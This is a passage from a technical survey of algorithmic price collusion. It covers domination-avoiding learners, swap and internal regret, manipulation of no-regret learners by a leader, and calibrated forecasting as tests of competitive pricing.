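| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.76 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 2.19 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 2.50 |

A price of 4 earns more than 5 in every column, and 2 earns more than 1, so both sellers drop 5 and 1. They keep 4 at first because it is the best reply to a rival that charges 5. Once 5 is gone, 3 earns more than 4 in every remaining column, so they drop 4 too. The elimination stops there, because 2 is the better reply to 2 and 3 is the better reply to 3.

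The proof follows the same steps. Suppose an agent keeps playing an action $a$ in a lasting share of rounds, even though $a'$ earns more against every action the others play in a lasting share of rounds. Then $a$ can match $a'$ only in rounds when another agent plays an action whose share of rounds goes to zero. Those rounds make up a vanishing share of the history, so for any given $\delta$, $a'$ eventually $\delta$-dominates $a$, and a domination-avoiding agent has to stop playing $a$. Repeating this argument for each successive layer of actions proves the theorem.

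To turn this into a statement about prices, let $p$ be the highest price still in use and $p-\Delta$ the next one down. Undercutting is least attractive when the rival also charges $p$. Even then it pays if

$$\frac{p-\Delta}{1+e^{-\Delta}} > \frac p2, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{2\Delta}{1-e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The lowest remaining price is eliminated if it is less than $2\Delta/(e^{\Delta}-1)$. For $\Delta=1$, the upper and lower thresholds are 3.16 and 1.16, so the prices 2 and 3 survive. The thresholds are always $2\Delta$ apart and the competitive price lies between them, so every surviving price is within two grid steps of it. Nisan and Zerah prove the same result for two identical sellers when buyers can choose not to buy. Their result covers the standard market and provides the missing proof for logit demand.

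How much this protects buyers depends on the price grid. With 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.47 to 1.92, no price above about 1.54 survives, whereas many pairs of Q-learning sellers settled at 1.78. On the coarse grid in the table, two sellers that stay at 3 each earn 1.50, which is 50% more than they earn at the competitive price. A seller that chooses its own grid could exploit this.

### Which algorithms qualify

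| Learner | Mean-based | Domination-avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play (best reply to the rival's past mix) | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplicative weights, fixed rate and known horizon | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplicative weights, decaying rate | No | Yes |
| Internal-regret minimizers | No | Yes |
| Q-learning with foresight | No | No |

Programmers usually let the learning rate of multiplicative weights decay because they do not know in advance how long the algorithm will run. If the rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, the first quarter of the rounds counts as much as the other three quarters together. An action that did well early can therefore keep a high weight even after its average has fallen behind. But it cannot keep that weight if it has lost almost every round. Even if the rounds it did not lose are the first 1%, where rounds count most, they contribute only 10% of the total.

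The argument for internal-regret minimizers is short. Scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let $c$ be the smallest difference between any two unequal payoffs. Suppose $a'$ $\delta$-dominates $a$ up to round $T$, and the agent has played $a$ in $N$ rounds. In at most $\delta T$ of them was $a$ at least as good, so replacing $a$ by $a'$ there would have lost at most 1 each time. In each of the others it would have gained at least $c$. Hence

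$$R_{\text{int}} \ge c\,(N-\delta T) - \delta T.$$

If $N$ is a fixed share of $T$ and $\delta$ is small enough, internal regret grows in proportion to $T$, contradicting the algorithm's guarantee. (The full proof also covers domination that comes and goes.) The argument fails for external regret because always playing $a'$ would also replace the agent's better choices in the remaining rounds. For example, in the price cycle, 95.5 is a good substitute for 100 but a very poor one for 5.

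The class also includes agents that react to context. An agent can run a separate domination-avoiding learner for each of finitely many contexts, such as each pair of prices from the previous round, and the combination is still domination-avoiding. Contexts that rarely come up cover too few rounds to matter much. If an action has lost in almost every round overall, it has also lost in almost every round of any context that comes up often, so the learner for that context will rarely play it.

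### Foresight and careless estimates

Q-learning goes wrong because it values future rounds. Its memory of the last prices cannot be the cause on its own, because that memory is a finite context and the result about contexts covers it. When two sellers both charge 1.78, a price of 1.60 would have earned more in every round, so a seller that avoids dominated actions would have to leave 1.78. A Q-learning seller stays because its estimate for the cut includes the price war that follows, which made cutting unprofitable in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues.

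Nisan and Zerah liken this to the marshmallow test, in which a child gets a second sweet for not eating the first one straight away. They say the main limitation of their approach is that "sufficiently clever" agents will fail the condition and be able to collude. To meet the condition, the owner of a pricing program must therefore give up an ability that is useful elsewhere. Cars that negotiate a junction, for example, do better if they can pass up a small gain now.

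Programs can also fail without foresight. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) finds that programs that cannot learn to punish anyone still cooperate on dominated actions. For example, suppose two sellers each choose between a High and a Medium price. Each earns 8 if both charge High and 5 if both charge Medium. If only one charges Medium, it earns 9 and the other earns 2. Each seller's program keeps one estimate per price, updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged, and experiments rarely.

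While both programs charge High, their estimates for High stay near 8. Then one program tries Medium, earns 9 and switches. The other soon follows, both earn 5, and their estimates for Medium fall. Their estimates for High are still close to 8, because neither program is charging it any more, so both go back to High. Medium earns more whichever price the rival charges, but the programs never compare the two prices against the same behaviour by the rival.

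Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling and prove that it disappears if the program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for example by working out what the other prices would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, found the same contrast in simulated markets. Programs that ignored future profits priced competitively when they made such calculations, but set markedly different prices when they learned only from the price they had charged. High prices can also arise without Q-learning. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), programs that fit a faulty model and charge the best price under that model can drift to high prices together, even when they experiment independently.

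As *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts, some economists call such outcomes "spurious" collusion and reserve "genuine" for prices sustained by reward and punishment. Buyers pay the same either way, and a test for dominated actions detects both. But these programs show that Nisan and Zerah are too optimistic in expecting "any learning algorithm worth its salt" to meet the condition. A common textbook method can fail it even without foresight, and because the failure raises profits, the program's owner has little reason to fix it.

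### How long the cascade takes

The theorem puts no limit on how long elimination takes. Each layer must wait until play from the previous layer is a small share of the history, and these waits multiply. In the five-price market, suppose the rival charged 5 for the first 1,000 rounds and has charged 4 ever since. A price of 4 earned 0.28 more per round than 3 in the first phase but earns only 0.19 less in the second, so 3 needs about 1,460 rounds of the second phase to catch up on total profit. With $\delta$ at 1%, 4 does not meet the definition of being dominated by 3 until round 100,000.

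The proven bounds are correspondingly poor. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' bound is of order $k^{3k}\sqrt{T\log k}$ rounds, and for 20 prices the factor $k^{3k}$ alone is about $10^{78}$. That is an upper limit, but Wu, Xu and Yao (2021), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, showed that exponential waits can occur. In their "diamond in the rough" game, two players have $K$ actions each, and both do best when each plays action $K$. At the start, only the first player's action 1 is dominated. Once it is removed, the second player's action 1 becomes dominated, then the first player's action 2, and so on for $2K-2$ steps. A player who chooses a high-numbered action too early incurs a heavy penalty.

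For a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights and fictitious play, Wu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1/4, one of the players gives no weight to action $K$ in any of the first $3^{K-2}$ rounds. The proof assumes a large penalty and a learning rate that never rises. That is 1.6 million rounds for 15 actions and 387 million for 20. Each action scores very well until it becomes dominated, and its accumulated score then takes a long time to fall. Minimizing swap regret does not help. With ten actions, algorithms that do this were still stuck on the first few after $10^8$ rounds.

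Wu and colleagues cut the time this takes to a polynomial number of rounds with an algorithm that gradually discounts old payoffs, provided that every player uses it. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) points out that this algorithm lacks a regret guarantee. The paper's own algorithms efficiently reach an equilibrium free of dominated actions, but they require players to coordinate their experiments, which is hard to expect of competitors.

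Pricing seems to be a much easier case, judging by the simulations. One likely reason is that learners usually start by trying everything. Against a rival that charges each of the five prices equally often, a price of 3 earns 1.50 on average, while 2 and 4 earn 1.33, so a program can go straight to 3 without working down from the highest price. This is a reason for optimism about ordinary learners that start from scratch, but not a guarantee for every learner that avoids dominated actions. The worry about time also applies to other programs. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that collusion between Q-learners without memory is bound to break down, but the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor.

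### Where nothing is dominated

The condition rules out only the actions that elimination removes, and in the oldest pricing model elimination removes none. Suppose two sellers with no costs choose among the prices 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and equal prices split it. A price of 0.9 earns more than 1 if the rival charges 1, but both earn zero if the rival charges 0.1. That tie is enough to keep the price of 1 from being eliminated. Such ties do not occur in the logit market, where even an expensive seller keeps a few customers.

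Two programs can use the tie to collude. Suppose both charge 0.1 in the first of every 100 rounds and 1 in the other 99, and each switches permanently to multiplicative weights if its rival deviates. A price of 1 ties with every price from 0.2 to 0.9 in the first round of each hundred, when they all earn zero, and it beats 0.1 in the other 99. No price beats 0.1 in the first round. With $\delta$ below 1%, neither program plays a dominated action while the pattern lasts, so both are domination-avoiding, and together they earn 99% of the monopoly profit.

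This pattern has high external regret, since always charging 0.9 would have earned far more. But also requiring low external regret would still allow high profits. The random common price that gives two such sellers 74% of the monopoly profit, rounded to a fine grid, meets both conditions, because ties or winning rounds keep each of its prices from counting as dominated. The theorems for this market show that mean-based sellers could not keep up either pattern. Internal-regret minimizers could not do so either. In the first pattern, for example, replacing every 1 with 0.9 would gain 0.4 in 99 of every 100 rounds.

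## The case for swap and internal regret

Neither seller has external regret in the price cycle of 5 and 100, but swap regret measures what a seller would gain by replacing each of the two prices separately with a better one.

| Price both charge | Profit earned | Best reply | Profit from the best reply | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 95.45 | 94.45 | 44.45 |

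Averaged over the cycle, these gains come to 2.5 a round, more than half of the seller's profit. Most of this comes from replacing the price of 100, so internal regret is also high, at 2.1 a round. Swap regret is the sum of the best gains from replacing each action, and internal regret is the largest of those gains, so the two go to zero together when the set of prices is fixed. Internal regret is the older measure, and Blum and Mansour introduced swap regret in 2005.

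### When both sellers have low swap regret

If both sellers have vanishing swap regret, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium. The simple logit market has only one, by the same undercutting argument that eliminates dominated prices. In any correlated equilibrium with finitely many prices, if the highest price in use were above 2, a seller told to charge it would earn more by charging slightly less. If the lowest price were below 2, a seller told to charge it would earn more by raising it. Both sellers must therefore charge exactly 2, the competitive price.

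Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report that two groups have shown the same for a more general duopoly, where the average price over time converges to the competitive price if both sellers have vanishing swap regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, by one of these groups (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), proposes low swap regret as the definition of competitive pricing. This definition is appealing partly because a seller can meet it whatever its rivals do.

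The result has two limits. First, requiring no swap regret cannot rule out a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. On the coarse grid of prices from 1 to 5, two sellers that both charge 3 are in equilibrium, because the grid has no price slightly below 3 for either to move to. Second, both sellers must have no swap regret. If one seller in the simple logit market charges 5.87 in every round, a rival with no swap regret will settle on its best reply, about 4.59. The first seller then earns 1.28 a round and the second 3.59, compared with 1 each at the competitive price.

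The first seller in this example fails even the weaker test, since always charging 3.6 would have earned it about 2.6 a round. But its intent is unclear from its record because, as Hartline points out, nobody can distinguish such a leader from an ignorant seller that just posts a high price. High swap regret may therefore come from collusion or from a bad algorithm, though low swap regret is still good evidence that a seller is competing.

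Swap regret ignores how rivals would react to a price cut, so an economist might call it the wrong benchmark. Policy regret includes those reactions by comparing a seller's earnings with what another pricing policy would have earned if the rivals had responded to it. But Arora and colleagues showed in 2018 that learners without policy regret can reach a strictly larger set of outcomes than the correlated equilibria, and Hartline and colleagues regard the additional outcomes as collusion. Policy regret cannot rule out prices that are sustained by the threat of a price war. For the Q-learning sellers at 1.78, for example, staying at that price is better than a one-round cut once the losses from the price war are counted.

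### What a seller's own prices reveal

Sellers often have good reasons to vary their prices. Hotels in a business district face more demand during the week, and if they all charge more on those days, they are responding to the market. A useful criterion has to permit this without requiring anyone to list what each seller knows.

Camara, Hartline and Johnsen suggested in 2020 that when an agent plays different actions in different rounds, it reveals that it can tell those rounds apart. Low swap regret then means that the agent has made full use of that information. If a hotel charges one price on weekdays and another at weekends, each price has to be the best one for the days on which the hotel charges it.

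External regret does not require this, and a well-informed seller can exploit that. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Seller 2 charges every buyer 0.66. Seller 1's expected profits can be calculated from the areas of the regions in which buyers choose its product.

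| Prices of seller 1 | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to low-value buyers, 0.66 to the rest | 0.178 |
| 0.52 to everyone (the best fixed price) | 0.177 |
| 0.30 to low-value buyers, 0.60 to the rest | 0.191 |
| 0.30 to low-value buyers, 0.52 to the rest | 0.197 |

Seller 1 narrowly avoids external regret. It does well with low-value buyers, which hides that it is declining to compete for the others. Its swap regret, which treats the two prices separately, is about 0.019 per round.

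Seller 2 fails the external-regret test, which weakens this example. The seller would earn 0.137 a round by always charging 0.60, compared with 0.130 at 0.66. A regulator who tested both sellers for external regret would still catch one of them.

### Building a swap-regret learner

A program can achieve low swap regret by combining external-regret learners. Blum and Mansour's construction uses $k$ of them, one for each action, and they can all be copies of multiplicative weights. The learner for action $a$ searches for the best substitute for $a$. In each round, the program does the following:

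1. Ask every learner for its recommended probabilities, and write those of the learner for $a$ as row $a$ of a $k \times k$ matrix $A$.
2. Find probabilities $x$ that satisfy $xA = x$. This is the stationary distribution of the matrix.
3. Draw an action from $x$ and play it.
4. Work out the payoff vector $u$, which lists what every action would have earned, and report $x_a u$ to the learner for $a$.

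In step 2, the program chooses $x$ so that $x = xA$. If it picked a learner at random with probabilities $x$ and then followed that learner's advice, it would play each action with the probabilities given by $xA$. The chance of playing $a$ therefore equals the chance of consulting the learner for $a$, so the program can assign each learner exactly the share of play that belongs to its action. Such an $x$ always exists, and the program can find it by solving linear equations.

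Take one round with two prices, Low and High. The learner for Low recommends Low with probability 0.8 and High with probability 0.2. The learner for High recommends 0.6 and 0.4. The stationary distribution is 0.75 for Low and 0.25 for High, because

$$0.75 \cdot 0.8 + 0.25 \cdot 0.6 = 0.75.$$

Suppose Low would earn 4 in this round and High would earn 8. The program's expected payoff is $0.75 \cdot 4 + 0.25 \cdot 8 = 5$. The program divides the payoffs between the learners as follows.

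| Learner | Reported payoff of Low | Reported payoff of High | Earnings from its own advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Low | 3 | 6 | $0.8 \cdot 3 + 0.2 \cdot 6 = 3.6$ |
| For High | 1 | 2 | $0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 2 = 1.4$ |

The learners' earnings add up to 5, which is what the program expects to earn. Both learners will shift towards High, but the learner for Low receives a signal three times as strong, because the program was three times as likely to play Low.

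The proof of the general bound uses the same accounting. Let $R$ be the most external regret that any of the learners can have after $T$ rounds, and let $f$ be any swap rule. The learner for $a$ does nearly as well as always recommending $f(a)$, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^T x_a^t\,(A_a^t \cdot u^t) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^T x_a^t\,u^t_{f(a)} - R,$$

where $A_a^t$ is its row of the matrix. Now add up these inequalities over all $k$ actions. The left side becomes $\sum_t (x^tA^t)\cdot u^t$, which equals $\sum_t x^t \cdot u^t$, the program's own expected earnings. The right side becomes what the program would have earned under the swap rule, minus $kR$. Swap regret is therefore at most $kR$, and if $R/T$ goes to zero, so does swap regret per round.

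The argument needs learners whose guarantee holds for every sequence of payoffs. The payoffs to the learner for $a$ depend on $x_a$, which all the other learners influence, so they can't be treated as independent draws from a fixed distribution. A program that observes only its own profit can use the same kind of estimates in the construction that Exp3 uses. The stronger guarantee makes learning slower as the number of actions grows.

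The construction is unnecessary when there are only two actions. Besides leaving both actions unchanged, a swap rule can do one of three things: always play the first action, always play the second, or exchange them. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two rules. So if external regret vanishes, swap regret does too, and the two criteria differ only when there are three or more actions.

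### A leader that plans ahead

Low swap regret also protects a learner from an opponent, called the leader, that knows its algorithm. The leader's Stackelberg value $V$ is the most it can earn per round by committing to one mix of actions when the other player best responds. If the learner has vanishing external regret and none of its actions is weakly dominated, the leader can get arbitrarily close to $V$ by playing almost the same mix in every round, because the learner ends up playing its best reply to that mix.

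A leader that changes its behaviour over time can sometimes do much better. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a game with three actions for the learner. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell. The 0.01 stands for a small number that, in the proof, depends on the learner's algorithm.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
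| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the leader loses 2. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right and exactly 0 when the learner plays Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

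Suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, roughly as a mean-based algorithm does. The leader plays Top for 1,000 rounds and then Bottom for another 1,000.

| Rounds | Leader plays | Learner plays | Totals of Left, Mid and Right at the end | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | Top | Left | 10, −1,000, 0 | 0 |
| 1,001–1,010 | Bottom | Left | 0, −990, 0 | 0 |
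| 1,011–2,000 | Bottom | Right | −990, 0, 0 | 1,980 |

The leader earns 0.99 a round because its play in the first half gives Mid such a bad record that the learner ignores Mid throughout the second half, when Mid would have been the best reply. Deng and colleagues prove that the leader can earn nearly 1 a round in this way against any mean-based learner.

The learner earns zero in total, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no external regret either. But if it had played Mid wherever it played Right, it would have earned another 990. A program that uses Blum and Mansour's construction would quickly switch from Right to Mid, and the leader would then start losing 2 a round. The program's learner for Right gives weight to the rounds in which the program is likely to play Right, and in those rounds the leader plays Bottom, so Mid's poor results from the first half hardly count.

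### Why low swap regret stops the leader

The protection holds in every finite two-player game. After a long history, sort the rounds by the learner's action. Let $s_b$ be the share of rounds in which the learner played $b$, and $y^b$ the leader's mix of actions in those rounds. Let $\rho_b$ be how much more per round the learner would have earned there with its best reply to $y^b$. The learner's swap regret per round is then

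$$r = \sum_b s_b\,\rho_b.$$

If $\rho_b = 0$, then $b$ is a best reply to $y^b$, and the leader earned at most $V$ per round in those rounds, by the definition of the Stackelberg value. If $\rho_b$ is positive, the leader may have earned more. The most it can earn while $b$ stays within $\rho_b$ of a best reply is the solution of a linear programme, a maximization in which the goal and all the constraints are linear. Loosening a constraint in such a problem raises the maximum at most in proportion, so the leader earned at most $V + C\rho_b$, where the constant $C$ depends only on the game. Averaging over the learner's actions gives

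$$\sum_b s_b\,(V + C\rho_b) = V + C\,r.$$

As swap regret per round goes to zero, the leader's average payoff cannot stay above $V$. In the three-action game, $C$ is 2 and the learner's swap regret was 990/2,000, or 0.495 per round. The bound is therefore 0.99, exactly what the leader earned per round.

But the constant can be large. Hartline gives a game in which the leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ from Right when the leader plays Up, and 0 otherwise. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0, because a best-responding learner never plays Left against Up. But a learner that plays Left against Up in every round has a swap regret of only $\varepsilon$ per round and gives the leader 1 each time. A learner with small but positive swap regret can therefore let a leader earn far more than its Stackelberg value.

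Low swap regret is also necessary for full protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to turn any sequence of payoffs on which a learner has high swap regret into a game where a leader can exploit that learner. The leader has one action for each round of the sequence. By playing these actions in order, it earns a total of half the learner's swap regret, although its Stackelberg value is at most zero. So a learner without low swap regret is vulnerable in some game, though that game may not resemble a market. Deng and colleagues prove that low external regret is enough to stop the leader from beating its Stackelberg value if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, or if the learner has only two actions.

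### Manipulation that pays both sellers

A leader in a market can gain without exploiting its rival, since both sellers can gain at the buyers' expense. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which this happens while both sellers have vanishing external regret. Neither seller has private information, costs are zero, and the buyers' values come from the same distribution in every round. The table gives the profits of seller 1 and seller 2, leaving out tiny adjustments that break ties.

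| | Seller 2 charges 1 | Seller 2 charges 2 | Seller 2 charges 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.850, 0.300 | 0.872, 0.385 |
| Seller 1 charges 2 | 0.770, 0.615 | 1.230, 0.770 | 1.700, 0.450 |
| Seller 1 charges 3 | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.230 | 1.845, 1.155 |

In equilibrium both charge 2. Suppose seller 2 uses a mean-based algorithm, and seller 1 charges 1 for 1,000 rounds and then 3 for 1,100 rounds. In the first phase, seller 2 settles on 1, with 3 just behind in total profit and 2 well behind. When seller 1 raises its price to 3, a price of 3 quickly takes the lead for seller 2 as well. A price of 2 would now earn seller 2 more per round, but it starts 85 behind and gains only 0.075 a round, so it would need about 1,133 rounds to catch up, and seller 1 stops after 1,100.

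| Total over 2,100 rounds | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 2,583.0 | 1,617.0 |
| Actual earnings | 2,644.5 | 1,655.5 |
| Best fixed price (3 for both) | 2,644.5 | 1,655.5 |
| After the best swap | 2,799.5 | 1,738.0 |

Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and neither could have earned more with a fixed price. But both have positive swap regret. Seller 1 would have earned more if it had charged 2 each time it chose 1, and seller 2 would have earned more if it had charged 2 each time it chose 3.

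This repairs the weakness of the example with private information, in which one seller had external regret. Buyers are harmed only slightly, though. They pay 3 in a little over half of the rounds and 1 in the others, so the average price rises from 2 to about 2.05. Swap regret would detect the scheme, but so would a check for dominated actions, because seller 1 charges 1 for 1,000 rounds when a price of 2 would earn it more whatever seller 2 charges. The example does show that an honest seller with a standard algorithm can end up in a collusive pattern because of what its rival does, and that both sellers would pass a test for external regret.

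### Games with private information or several moves

The proof that low swap regret stops a leader treats each action as a single choice. In many games, however, a strategy is a plan that specifies what to do for each piece of private information or at each stage of play. The number of possible plans grows very fast. A seller that can charge 15 prices on each of 10 kinds of day has about 577 billion plans.

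Minimizing swap regret over whole plans would still protect the learner, because the proof works if every plan counts as an action. But this minimization is computationally intractable. Minimizing swap regret one action at a time is feasible, but Hartline notes that games with several moves and Bayesian games, in which players have private information, need a stronger condition.

A measure called profile swap regret resolves this. Write the learner's plan in round $t$ as a vector $x^t$ and the opponent's as a vector $y^t$. Each player's payoff is linear in either vector when the other stays fixed. Average payoffs therefore depend on the history only through the matrix

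$$M = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T y^t \otimes x^t,$$

which contains the average product of every entry of $y^t$ with every entry of $x^t$. Many different histories lead to the same $M$. Let $g(x,y)$ be what the learner would gain by playing its best reply to $y$ instead of $x$. Profile swap regret per round is the smallest average gain among all the histories that would produce the same matrix:

$$\min \sum_i w_i\, g(x_i,y_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\,(y_i \otimes x_i) = M,$$

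where the weights $w_i$ are not negative and add up to 1.

If this minimum is zero, a learner who always played a best reply could have produced the same matrix. The leader's average payoff depends only on the matrix, so the leader earned what it would have earned against that learner, which is at most its Stackelberg value. Grouping the actual rounds by the learner's plan gives one of the permitted histories, so profile swap regret never exceeds swap regret over whole plans.

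In *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026) credit profile swap regret to a 2025 paper by Arunachaleswaran and others, which proved that having none is equivalent to being safe from manipulation and that efficient algorithms can minimize it. The 2026 paper gives a simpler algorithm, which tracks the gap between the matrix of actual play and a matrix built entirely from best replies. In each round, the algorithm solves a zero-sum game to find a plan that keeps new play from pushing further in the direction of the existing gap, whatever the opponent does. The average gap then shrinks to zero.

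## The case for calibrated forecasts

Some programs minimize swap regret by adjusting their own actions directly. Another kind of program first forecasts what its rivals will do, then plays the action that would earn the most in that round if the forecast were right. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) calls this "predict-then-act". If the forecasts are calibrated, this kind of program also has vanishing swap regret, and other people can use its forecasts.

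### From calibrated forecasts to correlated equilibrium

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved the connection between calibrated forecasts and correlated equilibrium. For example, in the small market with Low, Medium and High prices, suppose a seller's rival never charges Medium, so the seller only has to forecast the probability $q$ that the rival charges High. High is never the seller's best reply. Low earns $3+4q$ on average and Medium earns $1+8q$, so Medium is the better reply when $q$ is above 1/2.

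| Forecast of High | Rival's prices in those rounds | Seller's price | Profit earned | From Low | From Medium | From High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 High, 4 Low | Low | 19 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| 60% | 3 High, 2 Low | Medium | 29 | 27 | 29 | 24 |
| 80% | 4 High, 1 Low | Medium | 37 | 31 | 37 | 32 |

The forecasts are calibrated, and no swap of one price for another would have increased the seller's earnings. The seller earned 66 in the ten rounds in which it charged Medium, and would have earned 58 in those rounds by charging Low or 56 by charging High.

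In general, whenever an agent played some action $a$, that action was a best reply to its forecast for the round. Expected payoffs are linear in the forecast, so $a$ is also a best reply to the average of those forecasts. Because the forecasts are calibrated, this average matches what the rival actually did in those rounds, so no single substitute for $a$ would have earned more over them. In the table, the average forecast when the seller charged Medium was 70%, and the rival charged High in seven of those ten rounds.

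Imperfect calibration costs the agent a proportionate amount. Let $N_p$ be the number of rounds with forecast $p$, now a list of probabilities for all the rival's actions, and let $\rho_p$ be the frequencies of those actions in the same rounds. If two payoffs never differ by more than $h$, then

$$R_{\text{swap}} \le h \sum_p N_p\, \lVert \rho_p - p \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. The sum is the calibration error for several outcomes.

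If every player forecasts and replies in this way, the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In the small market, both sellers end up at Low. With three or more players, each must forecast the others' joint behaviour, because its best reply can depend on which combinations of their actions occur.

The proof also requires a fixed rule for breaking ties, so that a given forecast always leads to the same action. Foster and Vohra show why with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round, which makes heads and tails equally good replies, and both alternate between the two, playing heads in the same rounds. Their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the coins always match, and the losing player could have won every round by swapping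 heads and tails.

Calibration does not narrow down the outcome any further than no swap regret does. Foster and Vohra prove that in almost every game, calibrated forecasters who play best replies can end up at any correlated equilibrium. For example, on the coarse grid of prices from 1 to 5, two sellers can still stay at 3.

### Why the forecaster has to randomize

A rival that can work out the forecast in advance can defeat any deterministic forecaster by charging High whenever the forecast of High is below 50%, and Low otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and forecasts of the same value are all wrong in the same direction, so their errors never cancel. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) traces this argument to Oakes and Dawid, and describes a remedy in which the forecaster computes a deterministic forecast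 and then randomly rounds it by a small amount.

Suppose the forecaster announces 45% or 55% with equal probability, and the rival has to choose its price before the draw. The rival can no longer save its High prices for the rounds with the lower forecast. If it charges High half the time, the frequency of High prices after either forecast is about 50%, only 5 points from what was announced. If it charges High more often, the forecaster can announce higher values.

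*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) proves that some randomized strategy works against every rival, starting from an easier problem in which the forecaster knows the rival's strategy. The forecaster could then announce the true probability of High, rounded to the nearest 10%, so a forecast of 70% would mean a true probability between 65% and 75%. Over enough rounds with that forecast, the frequency of High would be within 5 points of the average true probability, and so within 10 points of the forecast.

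Forecasting against an opponent who wants to make the calibration error large is a zero-sum game. With finitely many rounds and forecast values, the minimax theorem applies: a player who may randomize can guarantee as much by committing to a strategy first as by replying to the opponent's. A single randomized strategy therefore keeps the error small against every opponent. According to Hart, Foster and Vohra received many rejections without review because the result "cannot be true". Their proof constructs the strategy, which Hart's only shows to exist.

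A forecaster doesn't need to randomize to meet a relaxed condition called smooth calibration, which pools nearby forecasts. Roth and Shi (2024) explain in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* that players converge to Nash equilibrium if their replies change gradually with smoothly calibrated forecasts.

### What forecasts offer that regret does not

Calibrated forecasts are attractive mainly because one forecast can serve users with different payoffs. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, give the example of a planner who earns \$100 from a picnic if it stays dry and loses \$900 if it rains. The planner should cancel if the probability of rain is above 10%. Someone with different stakes has a different threshold but can use the same forecast, whereas a swap-regret algorithm needs each user's payoffs and has to run separately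 for each user. If the users are competing sellers, a shared forecaster resembles the mediator in the definition of a correlated equilibrium. In a market with several such equilibria, it could therefore help the sellers settle on one that suits them.

Outsiders can also check forecasts without knowing the agent's objective. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) studies how to estimate calibration error from only pairs of forecasts and outcomes, whereas calculating a seller's swap regret requires knowing its costs and the demand for its product.

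Calibrated forecasts are less useful for detecting collusion than they appear, because calibration alone does not rule out any price. Two Q-learning sellers that have settled at 1.78 could forecast each other perfectly and still not undercut, because each takes into account the price war that would follow. Requiring each seller to play the best reply for the current round does rule out 1.78, but an auditor needs the seller's payoffs to check compliance.

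A third reason is that many models already make forecasts. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which Fishelson and Mohri use as their example of forecasting with many outcomes. Training may not make these probabilities calibrated, and a good score on one measure of accuracy does not show that they are.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme et al., 2023) shows this with an event that happens in half of the rounds. A forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, whichever it says. Its average squared error is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 of a constant forecast of 50%. A user must bet each round. A bet on the event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. The user earns 0.3 a round by following the forecasts, but would earn 0.4 by always betting on the event. The paper proves that under every bounded scoring rule of this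 kind, a forecaster can score as well as the constant forecast and still mislead some user.

### When full calibration is more than a decision needs

Suppose the rival in the table had charged High in four of the five rounds forecast at 60%, and in three of the five forecast at 80%. Both forecasts would be wrong by 20 points, but the seller would still charge Medium in all ten rounds, earn 66 and have no swap regret, because only the average over the ten rounds matters for this seller.

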